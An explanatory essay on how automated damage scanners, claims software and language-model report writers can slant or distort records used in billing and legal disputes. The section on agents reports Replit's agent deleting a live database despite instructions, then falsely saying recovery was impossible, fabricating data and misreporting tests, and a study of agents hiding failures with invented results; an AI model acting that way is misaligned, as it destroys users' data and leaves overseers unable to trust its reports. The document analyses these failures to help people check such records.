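Hertz began scanning cars at Atlanta's airport in autumn 2024, using equipment from UVeye, a vehicle-inspection company. Cameras photograph each car at pickup and return, and software compares the images and flags any differences. By July 2025 the scanners were also at five other US airports, and renters had begun taking their bills to journalists.

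A customer of Thrifty, a Hertz brand, received a $440 charge for a one-inch scuff: $250 for the repair, $125 for processing and $65 for administration (Ismail, 2025, *This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage*). Hertz described the processing fee as the cost of detecting the damage and estimating its price. Another renter, Kelly Rogers, was billed $195 for a dent in a minivan door, according to The Star's *AI is making sure you pay for that ding* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. She, her husband and a Hertz employee had all checked the van at return and noticed no damage. "It could have been a shadow," she said. Adam Foley told CBS News, in *Behind the controversial AI tech used to inspect rental vehicles for damages*, that Hertz had billed him for two small dents he had not noticed.

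| Renter | Damage | Fees | Total | Discount for quick payment | What Hertz did after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty customer | $250 | $190 | $440 | $52 within two days, or $32.50 within seven | Confirmed the damage |
| Kelly Rogers | $80 | $115 | $195 | $65 within one day | Confirmed the damage |
| Adam Foley | $160 | $190 | $350 | None reported | Waived the charge |

Fees made up more than half of two of these bills. Fees that exceed the cost of processing a claim also lower the threshold, because the company loses the surplus as well as the repair money whenever it misses a charge.

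#### The discount and the reply time

The Thrifty customer wanted to ask about his bill before paying it. Hertz's chatbot could flag his claim for later review but could not connect him to a person. He could have called the normal Thrifty helpline, but the site did not make that clear, so he followed a link to send an email. Ismail reports that a reply could take up to ten days, and the last discount expired after seven. Senator Blumenthal (2025) gives the reply time as ten business days in his letter to Hertz's chief executive.

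The customer told Ismail that saving about $30 was not worth accepting responsibility. Others may well have taken the discount. A discount that expires before the customer gets an answer encourages people to pay without disputing the bill, which is what makes wrong charges profitable in the arithmetic above. Hertz may simply have wanted to settle claims quickly, as many businesses do, but the discount creates the same incentive either way.

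#### When a human looked

Hertz's spokesperson told the New York Times that the system created and sent damage reports automatically, and that an employee reviewed one only if the customer raised an issue after receiving the bill. Relying on press reports, Representative Nancy Mace wrote in a letter published by the House Oversight Committee (2025) that Hertz was apparently the only US car rental company to issue damage assessments without human review. Avis described its process as "human-led", and the owner of Enterprise said it did not use AI to review damage.

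In the $440 case, a Hertz agent checked the photographs and confirmed the damage, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hertz customer hit with $440 charge after AI inspection at Atlanta airport* (2025), which is some evidence that the scuff was real. But a review after the bill goes out reaches only customers who complain, so it doesn't help a renter who pays a wrong charge to get the discount. The reviewer also starts from an image in which the software has already marked a spot as damage, whereas the employee who met Rogers's minivan had to judge the door unaided.

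Charges can be wrong even when a company checks the photographs first. Hertz's competitor Sixt says on its website that its scanner photographs are "checked and verified". But in The Drive's article *It's Not Just Hertz*, two customers said Sixt had charged them for damage it later admitted was already there.

#### How UVeye sells the scanner

According to The Star, UVeye's website advertised that its technology found five times as much damage as manual checks, and that this damage was worth six times as much in total. These figures would appeal to a hire company, but mistaking dirt for damage, or old damage for new, could raise both.

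If the figures describe the same cars, the average item the scanner finds is worth a fifth more than the average item an employee finds. One would expect the opposite, since people are more likely to overlook small marks than large ones. Perhaps the scanner finds expensive damage under the car, where employees seldom look, or the price list sets high prices for small marks.

*From Clipboards to Cameras* (Vision Systems Design, 2025) reports that UVeye's marketing chief, asked for accuracy figures, said the system identified 96% of vehicle defects and manual inspections only 24%. That measure doesn't count false alarms, so a scanner that flagged every car as damaged all over would score 100%. UVeye was still claiming 96% accuracy in September 2026, when a Michigan dealer group began installing its scanners. *This Michigan Dealer Group Will Scan Your Car For Free With AI* (Carscoops, 2026)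 notes that the announcement did not explain how the company had calculated the figure.

UVeye has described the role of human inspectors in different ways. At the launch, its chief executive said the system would "complement manual checks" (Morris, 2025, *Hertz is rolling out AI-powered inspections*). A few months later, its marketing chief said it "removes the need for manual walkarounds". The company also cautions that its findings should assist a qualified technician, not replace one, but a hire company could easily forget this advice once it has automated the billing.

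On its sales page for hire companies, *All-in-One Car Rental Platform*, UVeye promises automated billing that will "increase recovery rates", under the heading "Repair Cost Recapture". Further down, it promises renters "no surprise charges". A very accurate scanner could do both. But the buyer is the hire company, which can measure its recovery rate every month and has much less reason to count surprise charges.

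UVeye told CBS News that it calibrates its scanners "to detect different levels of damage based on the client". This is sensible, because a luxury car dealer and a van hire firm care about different scratches. But two companies could scan the same door with the same equipment and produce different records, so nobody can judge a report by the name of the scanner alone.

#### How the companies defend it

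Hertz argues that manual inspection was worse. It called the old process "subjective and inconsistent" and said that scans give customers more confidence that they won't pay for damage that happened outside their rental. The argument has considerable merit, since a hurried employee can also blame the wrong renter and leaves no photographs. But a pickup scan that shows a dent protects the next driver only if she can see the scan. In Phoenix, a CBS crew who rented a car from Hertz asked at the counter to see the "before" images and could not view them.

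Hertz also said that more than 97% of scanned cars showed no billable damage. With over 675,000 rentals scanned by late August 2025, that leaves up to about 20,000 with damage that Hertz could bill for. The percentage doesn't show how many of those findings were right, or how many an employee would have made.

Hertz also said that its damage policy is the same however it inspects a car. But if the scanner finds five times as much damage, the same policy will produce many more bills.

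Blumenthal asked ten questions in his letter of August 26, 2025, and the answers to several would settle points that the press stories cannot. He asked how accurate the scanners and employees were, how Hertz measures the accuracy of each, the lowest accuracy Hertz had been willing to accept, and what limitations, if any, UVeye had disclosed. He also asked how many customers had appealed, how many had settled within the discount period, and in how many claims an employee's inspection had found no damage. A renter disputing a single bill could ask much the same questions.

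The complaints continued. Hertz told Inside Edition in December 2025 that "when we fall short, we make it right" (*Hertz Installs AI Scanners to Check Drivers' Cars for Damage*, 2025). Foley, whose charge Hertz had waived, thought it would have stood without national news coverage. Reynolds (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the Bill* that by April 2026 a congressional candidate was asking the Federal Trade Commission to look into the matter. Romjue, writing for the rental trade, called the episode a public relations setback and reported that the industry held its first open discussion of it at a trade show that May.

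These cases reached the press because customers objected, so they are a poor guide to how often the scanners are wrong. They are much better evidence of how Hertz had arranged the process, since the company's own statements show that it billed customers before reviewing the charges.

### Insurance software with a documented tilt

Insurers faced similar complaints decades before anyone used a language model to write a claim file. Colossus, a program from Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), helps insurers decide how much to offer people injured in car accidents for losses that have no receipt, such as pain. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) describes in detail how Allstate, a large US insurer, used it.

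An adjuster enters medical details, and the program applies about 10,000 rules to convert them into points for the injury's severity. A curve then converts the points into a dollar range. The insurer periodically "tunes" the program by updating the curve with recent settlements, which Allstate did separately in 119 regions.

Tuning can favor one side, because the result depends on which settlements are used. Suppose an insurer recently settled five similar neck injuries for $4,000, $5,000, $5,000, $6,000 and $15,000. The average is $7,000. If someone removes the $15,000 settlement as atypical, the average falls to $5,000, though every remaining figure is genuine. If adjusters then settle near $5,000, those settlements become data for the next round of tuning. Fitting a curve is more complicated than taking an average, but the effect would be in the same direction.

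State regulators began examining Allstate's practices in 2009. Until then, the Colossus program had been a "black box to regulators", a New York official said in PropertyCasualty360's *Allstate's Use of Colossus Cleared* (2010). The regulators found that Allstate had not tuned the program consistently across regions, and that there was "too much subjectivity" in the choice of earlier claims, according to ProgramBusiness' *Allstate Agrees to Pay $10M to States in Claims Handling Settlement*.

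Allstate agreed to pay $10 million, which went toward training the states' examiners and not to claimants. Under the terms reported in Insurance Journal (2010), it also had to notify claimants that it might use Colossus, select claims for tuning by a uniform method, and strengthen its audits. It could not require adjusters to settle claims based solely on the program's figure or reward them for settling close to it. The ban on rewards is useful well beyond insurance, because people are less likely to challenge a system's output when they are paid to agree with it.

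#### Was anyone underpaid?

The regulators did not find systematic underpayment, as Allstate pointed out. Allstate also said the review had confirmed that the software improved objectivity and efficiency. Robert Hartwig, president of an insurance industry institute, told CLM, an organization for claims professionals, that the examiners had found no convincing evidence that Allstate was using Colossus to systematically lowball claims.

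The examiners spent more than 8,500 hours on the examination and received data on nearly two million claims. But the lead regulators decided that they did not need to review individual claim files, which contain the details needed to judge whether an offer was too low for a particular injury. Their finding is therefore stronger evidence about broad patterns than about individual payments.

Mark Romano had been an expert on Colossus at Allstate and a sister company for almost ten years. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Insurers Can Manipulate Computer Systems to Broadly Underpay Injury Claims* (2012), he described how an insurer could reduce payments across the board, remove expensive claims from the tuning data, or encourage adjusters to play down the need for future treatment. The group also published testimony from a lawsuit against CSC, in which a CSC executive said that an insurer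 could tune the program to save a chosen amount, such as 15%. An executive also put the savings for some clients at around 19% of overall payouts. In a separate alert, the group argued that regulators seemed to have ignored evidence that Allstate had set out to turn claims into a "profit center".

An insurer that had been overpaying could cut its costs and still treat people fairly. Allstate had redesigned its claims process because its payments were rising faster than inflation and faster than the rest of the industry's. But choosing a savings target first and then adjusting the program to meet it is a poor way to find out what an injury is worth. CSC seems to have recognised that this looked bad. It originally sold Colossus as a way to save money and later emphasised consistency, according to the consumer group's report as described in Computerwoche's *Consumer group*.

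#### Cars beyond repair

Policyholders have made a similar argument about cars that are not worth repairing. The insurer usually owes the car's market value, which software estimates from the advertised prices of similar cars. Progressive, another large US insurer, used reports that reduced those prices by a "projected sold adjustment", on the ground that buyers usually negotiate a discount. Policyholders sued, alleging that used-car dealers now rarely negotiate and that the calculation excluded cars that had sold for the full asking price.

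Progressive agreed to pay about $48 million to settle a class action in New York, but in *Drummond v. Progressive* (2025), a federal appeals court would not let Pennsylvania policyholders sue as a class. The court reasoned that even if the adjustment was improper, each policyholder would have to show that she was paid less than her car was worth.

The renter of the scratched car would have the same difficulty. Proving that the company bills at 5% would show that its report deserves little weight, but not that the door was already scratched when she collected the car. This matters a great deal if the company has already charged her card and she has to sue to get the money back, and less if the company has to prove its claim.

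AI medical scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit, could produce a similar bias. In the US, what a doctor can charge for a visit depends partly on how complex it was. A scribe that lists every condition the patient mentioned might therefore support a higher charge than the doctor's own shorter notes would, even if every line is true. If billing rises after a clinic adopts a scribe, the old notes may have left out work the doctor did, or the new ones may make routine visits look complicated. Billing totals cannot show which happened, so someone would have to compare the notes with the recordings.

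### *Palmer v. Hoffman* and the problem of motive

Courts have long worried about records made by people who stand to benefit from them. *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) arose from a collision between a train and a car at a level crossing. Two days later, a railway official and a representative of a state commission interviewed the train's driver, who signed a statement. He died before the trial, and the railway offered his statement as a business record.

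The appeals court rejected the statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". The Supreme Court agreed on the result but gave a narrower reason. It held that a railway's business is running trains, and that the statement's "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading". If routinely taking such statements after accidents made them admissible, any company could manufacture evidence for itself.

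The drafters of the modern business records exception were wary of a test based on motive alone, because almost every business record serves the business that keeps it. A dissenting judge in the appeals court had warned that hardly any grocer's account book would pass such a test. So the drafters admitted routine records in general and let judges exclude untrustworthy ones. The present wording includes the method of preparation among the grounds for exclusion.

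The word "method" means that a judge can question how the record was prepared without finding a motive. The model has no stake in the $400, and UVeye's engineers may never have heard of the renter. But if the company set the threshold at 5% because wrong charges cost it little, that choice is part of how it prepared the record and bears directly on whether the result should be trusted. Even if the judge decides that the hearsay rule doesn't apply to the scanner's output, the reason for the threshold still bears on reliability and weight.

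The company would be right to reply that it has to set the threshold somewhere, and that a court shouldn't distrust a record merely because someone chose the settings. But an engineer who makes the scanner less sensitive because it mistakes raindrops for dents is correcting an error, while a manager who makes it more sensitive because revenue fell short of a target is not, even if both adjust the same setting. The useful evidence is therefore the reason for the change and the measure used to guide it. A company has a good answer to the charge of bias if it tuned the scanner against independently inspected cars, but not if it tuned the scanner against money recovered.

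The reasoning behind *Palmer* also suggests checking whether the hire company uses the same finding for any purpose where exaggeration would hurt it. Routine records tend to be accurate because the business itself relies on them and loses money if they are wrong. On its sales page, UVeye offers hire companies a visual history of each car to use when they sell it. If a hire company bills the renter for a 40 mm scratch and then discloses the scratch to the car's buyer, it has relied on its own record at some cost to itself. If it neither repairs the scratch nor mentions it at sale, the record looks more like a tool for litigation than a routine part of hiring out cars.

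### The role-swap test

Language models tend to adapt their answers to the person they are working for or talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. If the instructions for a damage report name the hire company as the client, that could influence a borderline finding. The role-swap test measures this kind of slant directly by giving the model the same source material twice and changing only the party named in the instructions.

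For the hire company, the test could run as follows:

1. Take the photographs and scanner output from 200 past rentals, including plenty of unclear cases.
2. Write two sets of instructions that are identical except that one names the hire company as the client and the other names the renter.
3. Generate a report for every rental under each set, in a fresh session each time.
4. Have people who do not know which instructions produced which report record its findings separately: whether there is a scratch, whether it is new, when it happened and what the repair costs. They should also note whether the report mentions facts such as glare or a missing photograph.
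5. Count the findings that change, and which party each change favours.

A model may give different answers to the same instructions, so the tester also runs one set of instructions twice as a baseline. In an invented example, the finding on whether the damage occurred during the rental changes in 8 of the 200 cases when the instructions stay the same, and in 30 when the named party changes. Of those 30 changes, 26 favour the named party. If the changes were random, they would split roughly evenly, and 26 or more would favour the named party less than once in 10,000 tests. The company would have good reason to conclude that the client's name was influencing the findings.

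Some changes are harmless. A report for the renter might sensibly explain how to appeal, and a model told to argue for one side should argue differently when told to argue for the other. But whether a pickup photograph shows a scratch should not depend on who is paying, so the tester should count changes in findings and ignore changes in tone or advice.

#### What the test can miss

A system can pass the test, producing the same record when the names change, and still be badly slanted. A template that always prints "damage occurred during rental" will print it for both parties. The scanner's threshold, the price list and the choice of photographs also stay the same, so the test cannot detect a slant in any of them. It also cannot detect a bias that the vendor trained into the model, unless that bias depends on the name.

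The company can check the threshold separately by running the same 200 rentals at 5% and at 50% and counting the bills that disappear. This shows how much money depends on the setting, but not which bills were right. The role-swap test has the same limitation. If the two versions disagree about a scratch, at least one is wrong or overconfident, but somebody still has to look at the photographs to work out which.

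The company may also end up testing something other than the system it uses. In ordinary use, the model's input may reveal who the client is through a logo in the photographs, the layout of the form, or instructions that the vendor wrote and the company has never seen. The tester has to swap or remove all of these clues. The result applies only to the version tested, so the company should repeat the test when the vendor updates the model.

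### A neutral or jointly chosen system

If the record holder's choices are the problem, an obvious remedy is to have someone else make them. English civil courts can similarly direct the two sides to share one human expert. With a shared damage scanner, both sides would accept the threshold before either knew the result. Neither could adjust the threshold afterward to win, and the renter would have less reason to suspect that anyone had.

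Renters are in no position to negotiate over scanner settings, because they meet the company's terms at a counter with a queue behind them. Somebody would have to negotiate on behalf of renters generally, such as a regulator, a consumer group or the banks that handle disputed card charges. Using an independent vendor is not enough by itself. UVeye is already independent of Hertz, but hire companies decide whether to buy its scanners. A vendor that earned a share of the money recovered would be even less neutral. A flat fee per scan would remove that direct reward, though the vendor would still want to keep its customer.

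Neutrality also does not make a system accurate. A scanner that can't tell a scratch from a shadow would make the same mistakes if both parties had chosen it, and their agreement might lead people to trust it more than they should. A full joint process is probably too elaborate for a $400 dispute. The company could get much of the benefit by searching the pickup photographs as thoroughly as the return ones, publishing its threshold, setting it at 50% or higher, and keeping any discount open until a person has answered the renter's question.

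## Checking the text for invented, missing and changed facts

A system that favours neither party can still get the facts wrong. Even if the renter had helped to choose the scanner, a language model would still turn photographs, forms and speech into sentences, and it could add, drop or alter a fact. Somebody therefore has to compare the text with the source material, which is much easier if they know roughly where each kind of mistake comes from.

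### How source material becomes a report

Suppose an attendant from the hire company also meets the renter at return and records their conversation. The system now uses sound as well as images, and it goes through several steps before anyone sees a report.

A speech model first turns the recording into text. It predicts the most plausible words for each stretch of sound, even when the sound is unclear, so "fifteen millimetres" spoken next to a busy road can become "fifty". Some speech models also produce words during silences, because nearly all the audio in their training data came with text. They transcribe any speech the microphone picks up, including a radio in the office.

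Software then labels who said what. Short answers and interruptions are hard to label correctly. If the attendant asks "Did you scrape it in a car park?" and the renter answers "No", one wrong label can make it look as if the renter brought up the car park.

Next, the system puts the transcript, the scanner's findings, the booking details and the company's instructions into one prompt for the language model. Anything missing from the prompt, such as something the attendant noticed but never mentioned, can appear in the report only by luck.

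The language model then writes the report in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. For each piece, it calculates how likely every possible option is, given the prompt and the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. The calculation doesn't require a word to have a basis in the source material. If the source material lacks something that reports usually include, the model may add it anyway, because it is often the most likely continuation. Future Policing's *Burglary Report done in ChatGPT* describes a scenario in which a patrol officer has ChatGPT write up a routine burglary. ChatGPT writes that he assembled "a task force comprising detectives from the property crimes division", and his supervisor calls him back to work to ask how he managed it.

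The model also has to make the report shorter than its sources, and it tends to drop hedges and details as it does so. For example, it might shorten "There's a mark, might be a scratch" to "a scratch", which reads better but makes a stronger claim.

| Error | Where it enters | What it could look like in a damage report |
|---|---|---|
| Speech misheard or invented | Transcription | "Fifteen" becomes "fifty" |
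| Background sound taken for an event | Transcription, then writing | A radio advert for a body shop becomes a repair quote |
| Speakers confused | Speaker labels | The attendant's guess becomes the renter's admission |
| Gap filled with what is usual | Writing | "The attendant showed the renter the damage", when she didn't |
| Hedge dropped | Writing | "Might be a scratch" becomes "scratch" |
| Detail omitted | Building the prompt, or writing | No mention that it was raining at pickup |

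### The officer who turned into a frog

The best-known example of background sound getting into a record comes from Heber City, Utah, where the police were testing two products that write reports from body-camera recordings. One of them, Draft One, made by the large police-technology supplier Axon, produced a report stating that an officer had turned into a frog. In FOX 13's *Ribbit ribbit! Artificial Intelligence programs used by Heber City police claim officer*, a police sergeant explained that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) brought the story to a national audience in January and dated the report to December 2025.

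*Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), in the local newspaper Park Record, gives a different version. It reports that the city's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council in late October about a draft report in which an officer became a frog. But he had heard the story from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city, and in that version the film was a Harry Potter film. Heber City's own trial seems to have started only in November. Perhaps both departments had a similar error with different films, or perhaps people began telling one department's story about the other. The original draft would help settle this, but Draft One doesn't keep its drafts.

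The mechanism is plausible in either version, since Draft One works only from the audio. The error was harmless because nobody could believe it. Sever's description of the rest of the report is more worrying: "Man, this really looks like an officer wrote it." If the television had been showing a crime drama, the background dialogue might have led Draft One to write that someone was holding a knife, and a tired sergeant might have approved the report.

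An error does harm in a dispute only if reviewers miss it and it changes the outcome. Reviewers usually catch absurd errors, but they can easily miss "left" for "right", Monday for Sunday, or "scratch" for "might be a scratch", and each of these could decide who pays. The other party may also struggle to prove that a small error is wrong. A renter could refute an absurd claim without any evidence, but she needs the recording to refute "she said she scraped it in a car park".

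Small errors also gain influence because people tend to read the report first. A review on the legal site Jotwell of a paper by law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson describes how a police report shapes the charges, the plea offer and the sentence. A damage report similarly shapes a dispute over a bill. Someone who has just read "new 40 mm scratch" will look at a blurry photograph taken at pickup differently from someone who has not.

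### A use-of-force report from one sentence and some images

US district judge Sara Ellis (2025) explained in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* why she had restricted federal immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists around Chicago. A footnote in the November opinion describes body-camera footage from October 3 in which an agent gives ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asks it to compile a narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that, to the extent that agents write use-of-force reports this way, it further undermines their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

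A sentence and a few images leave out most of what a use-of-force report is meant to record. Still images show little about the order of events and nothing about what anybody said. Under Department of Homeland Security policy, as summarised in the opinion, officers should give a warning before using force when feasible. A model that has to write a full narrative from so little may well add a warning, because such reports often include one. Whether the agent gave one could decide whether the force was lawful.

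The footnote is narrower than some accounts of it. Judge Ellis identified one instance and criticized the wider practice only conditionally. According to the summary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, she found that "multiple AI-assisted reports" conflicted with video evidence. She did find that several reports conflicted with video, but not that a model had written them. The summary left out her qualification, an error that checking it against the source would catch.

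Her findings also have less legal force than they did. In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (March 2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated the injunction order. The judges thought the case was probably moot and the injunction far too broad. They called the injunction's factual foundations "up for debate", including the ruling that the government's witnesses were categorically not credible, and warned future courts not to adopt the findings without more detailed analysis. The decision doesn't change the footage, so anyone can still check the footnote against the first 42 seconds of the video that Ellis cites.

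### Agents that report on their own actions

An incident log may come from an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer and then writes up what it did. The agent that wrote the log may therefore also have caused the incident.

*Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (The Register, 2025) relays Jason Lemkin's account of building an application in July 2025 with Replit, a service that writes software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, had told Replit's agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted his live database. It then wrote that he could not restore the data and that it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway and succeeded. The day before he reported the deletion, he had complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and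 misreporting the result of a software test.

The Register lists the agent's 4,000 invented people as a separate error from the data loss, but people often retell the story as if the agent had replaced the lost data with them to hide what it had done. The size of the loss is also weakly sourced, because the count in Tom's Hardware of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies comes from the agent's own statement.

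Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its false statement about recovery or lacked information about the options, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's engineers need to know which it was to fix the problem, but it matters much less to someone relying on the log, who would have given up on recoverable data in either case.

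Newer agents have had similar accidents. In July 2026, a developer reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had wiped his company's production database (Fortune, 2026). The agent's later explanation was that it had run tests that deleted the data by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged such problems and said it was working on them. The agent's explanation may be correct, but because a model generated it, it needs to be checked against the database's logs, just as a denial would.

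*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested the habit more systematically in agents built on 11 language models. Each of its 200 tasks had something wrong, such as a broken tool or a source that didn't match the request. The agents typically hid the failure by guessing results, running unsupported simulations, switching to a different source without reporting it, or fabricating files. Telling the agents not to do this reduced it only a little. The tasks were designed to provoke the behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

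This could easily happen with the scratched car if the company asks an agent to compare the pickup and return photographs and the pickup photographs fail to load. An honest agent would report that it made no comparison. "No scratch visible in pickup photographs" would be true only in the sense that the agent saw no pickup photographs. A reader couldn't detect the problem from the text alone, but could from a list of the files the agent opened. Claims about an agent's own actions therefore have to be checked against a log that the agent did not write.

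### How often models get it wrong

Early worry about invented text in transcripts centred on Whisper, a speech-to-text model from OpenAI. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through it and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of these inventions were harmful in themselves, for example because they described violence. Recordings with longer silences were more likely to produce them. The researchers tested the model as it stood in 2023, so the 1% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

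Later work has looked at the whole path from speech to finished document. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 450 medical notes that a language model had written from transcripts of consultations:

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, in the notes | 12,999 | 191 | 1.47% | 84 |
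| Omitted, from the transcripts | 49,590 | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 |

Inventions were more likely than omissions to be serious, but omissions were so much more common that serious omissions outnumbered serious inventions by more than three to one. Someone who checks only whether each sentence in a note is true would miss most of the serious errors.

The chance that a report contains an invention is also higher than the 1.47% rate per sentence, because a report has several sentences. If the same rate applied to a six-sentence damage report, and errors occurred independently in each sentence, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^6, or between 8% and 9%. For a note of 29 sentences, about the average in the study, it would be around 35%.

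Dropped hedges are harder to count, because a sentence that has lost its hedge is often still partly true. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models stated results more broadly than the originals did, even when told to be accurate. The odds of an overbroad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

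A model has more chances to invent facts in a longer document. A team at the phone maker Oppo found that nearly 20% of the errors in about 1,000 reports by AI research agents were plausible inventions, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*. One agent gave an investment fund's annual return over 20 years as exactly 30.2%, although no such figure is public. An exact figure like this is especially dangerous in a dispute because people tend to assume that somebody measured it.

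Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies and probably make fewer of these mistakes. The studies also didn't cover damage reports. A hire company that wants to know its error rate therefore has to check a sample of its own reports.

### Checking a report claim by claim

The check works on single claims, not whole sentences, and has five steps:

1. Split the report into claims that could each be right or wrong independently.
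2. Tie each claim to a place in the source material: a photograph, a second in the recording, a field on a form.
3. Mark every claim that has no such place, or that differs from what is there.
4. Go through the source material in the other direction, looking for facts that help the other party and are missing from the report.
5. Generate the report again several times from the same source material, and see which facts change.

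Suppose the hire company's system, now with a recording to draw on, writes a longer report about the scratch:

1. "The car was returned at 14:10 with a 40 mm scratch on the left rear door."
2. "Pickup photographs show no scratch on this door."
3. "The attendant inspected the door and confirmed the scratch."
4. "The renter stated that she had scraped the door in a car park."
5. "The damage occurred during the rental."
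6. "The door requires repainting at a cost of $400."

The sources are the booking log, the return scan, the pickup photographs, the company's price list and the recording. On the recording, the attendant looks at the door and says, "There's a mark on the back left, might be a scratch, it's pretty dirty." She asks, "Did you scrape it in a car park or something?" The renter answers, "No, I hadn't noticed it. It was pouring when I picked the car up."

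The six sentences contain ten claims:

| Claim | Place in the source material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Return at 14:10 | Booking log | Supported |
| 1b. Scratch on left rear door | Return scan | Supported |
| 1c. 40 mm long | Return scan | Supported |
| 2. No scratch in pickup photographs | One photograph of the door, with glare over the lower half | Partly supported |
| 3a. Attendant inspected the door | Recording | Supported |
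| 3b. She confirmed the scratch | Recording: "might be a scratch" | Changed: hedge dropped |
| 4. Renter said she scraped it | Recording: the attendant asked, and the renter said no | Contradicted: speakers confused |
| 5. Damage occurred during rental | None | Unsupported inference |
| 6a. Door requires repainting | None | Unsupported: gap filled |
| 6b. $400 | Price list | Supported |

Half of the claims pass. A claim is "supported" if the source material contains it, whether or not it is true. Claim 1b passes because the scanner flagged a scratch, but the mark may have been dirt. The price list gives $400, but that isn't evidence that the door needs $400 of work. This check finds only errors introduced in writing the text from the source material, so it misses any that were already in the source material.

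Claim 4 shows why the checker has to go back to the recording. If the transcript wrongly attributes the question to the renter, a checker who has only the transcript will pass the sentence because the two closely match.

#### Looking for what is missing

For the fourth step, the checker puts the report aside and reads the source material as the renter's adviser would. The report leaves out several facts that help the renter: glare covers the lower half of the door in the pickup photograph, it was raining hard at pickup, the door was dirty at return, the attendant was unsure, and the renter said that she hadn't noticed the mark. Each omission has an innocent explanation. A model told to write a short damage report will naturally leave out the weather, for example. But together, the missing facts change how a reasonable person would read the report's second sentence.

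It helps if a different person does this step, or at least if the same person does it before reading the draft, so that the draft's six confidently worded sentences don't influence what they look for.

A fact may also be missing before the model writes anything. Police in Texas searched a network of licence-plate cameras for a woman who had had an abortion, and a sergeant used Draft One for his report on the case. 404 Media notes that the report does not mention any concern for her from her family. An earlier police report in the same case doesn't mention it either, so the software may not have caused the omission. The body-camera recordings could show whether anybody raised such a concern.

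#### Generating the report again

Models usually choose among likely words partly at random, so a second run on the same source material gives slightly different text. Facts firmly based on the source should appear in nearly every run, while invented ones may appear in only some. If the company generates the report ten times and "40 mm" appears in all ten versions, the repainting in six and the car park admission in three, the last two deserve attention first.

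A statement that appears in every run can still be wrong. "The damage occurred during the rental" might appear in all ten reports because the company's instructions ask for a statement of when the damage happened. An error can also repeat because every run starts from the same faulty transcript, so at least some of the runs should start from the audio. A few runs may also miss an occasional invention. If it appears in 30% of runs, there is about a 17% chance (0.7^5) that none of five runs will contain it, and just under a 3% chance that none of ten will.

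Repetition is therefore an easy way to decide what to check, but it doesn't replace checking. A second model can do much of the splitting and matching, which makes the check affordable for a $400 bill, but it may share the first model's weaknesses. A person should at least check the claims that decide who pays.

#### The corrected report

After the check, the report might read: "The car came back at 14:10. The scanner flagged a 40 mm mark on the left rear door as a scratch. The attendant thought it might be a scratch and noted that the door was dirty. The only pickup photograph of this door shows no scratch, but glare covers the lower half. The renter said that she had not noticed the mark and that it was raining heavily at pickup. The listed charge for a scratch of this size is $400."

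The corrected report is about as long as the first version and makes a weaker case for the bill, which the company may not like. But the company could have lost badly with the first version. If the renter had obtained the recording and disproved the fourth sentence, a judge would have had little reason to trust the other five. The corrected report also gives the company a next step, which is to wash the door and look again.

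### People who approve drafts too readily

Most companies and police forces answer concerns about errors by pointing out that a person approves every draft. The protection this gives depends on how that person checks it, and the evidence on this is discouraging.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 family doctors a set of simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. Only one doctor addressed all four, and doctors sent over a third of the faulty drafts unedited. The sample was small and no real patients were involved. But the doctors were reading short texts on a subject they were qualified in, and a clerk at a busy hire desk is unlikely to do better.

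These systems are sold mainly on speed, which also discourages careful checking. Sever says one of his sergeants took eight minutes to finish a report that would have taken an hour. That is a real gain if the draft was right, but eight minutes leaves little time to replay a recording, so the sergeant probably checked the draft mostly from memory. David Ferguson, who heads an association of Utah defence lawyers, told the Park Record that he worries about the officer who thinks he can get the job down to 30 seconds.

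He also points out that an officer who reads a fluent account of an event may later recall details from it as though he had seen them. The review then makes matters worse, because the record appears to have two sources when it has only one. In the standard declaration at the end of a Draft One report, the officer states that the text accurately represents his recollection. He could sign this sincerely even after the draft had altered that recollection. The attendant at the hire company should therefore write or record what she saw before she reads any draft.

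Software can force people to pay some attention. Draft One puts prompts for missing details throughout its drafts, and the officer has to edit or delete each one before continuing. It also has a setting that inserts obvious errors into every report, so that nobody can approve a draft without reading it. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, tried this setting with six deputies for 90 days. The deputies checked their reports, much of the time saving disappeared, and the office decided not to buy the product. Sever, whose department had the setting turned off, said he hadn't been aware of it.

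Summit County's experience suggests that at least part of the advertised saving comes from reading less carefully. It doesn't prove this, because the office published no measurements and deputies also had to spend time fixing the planted errors.

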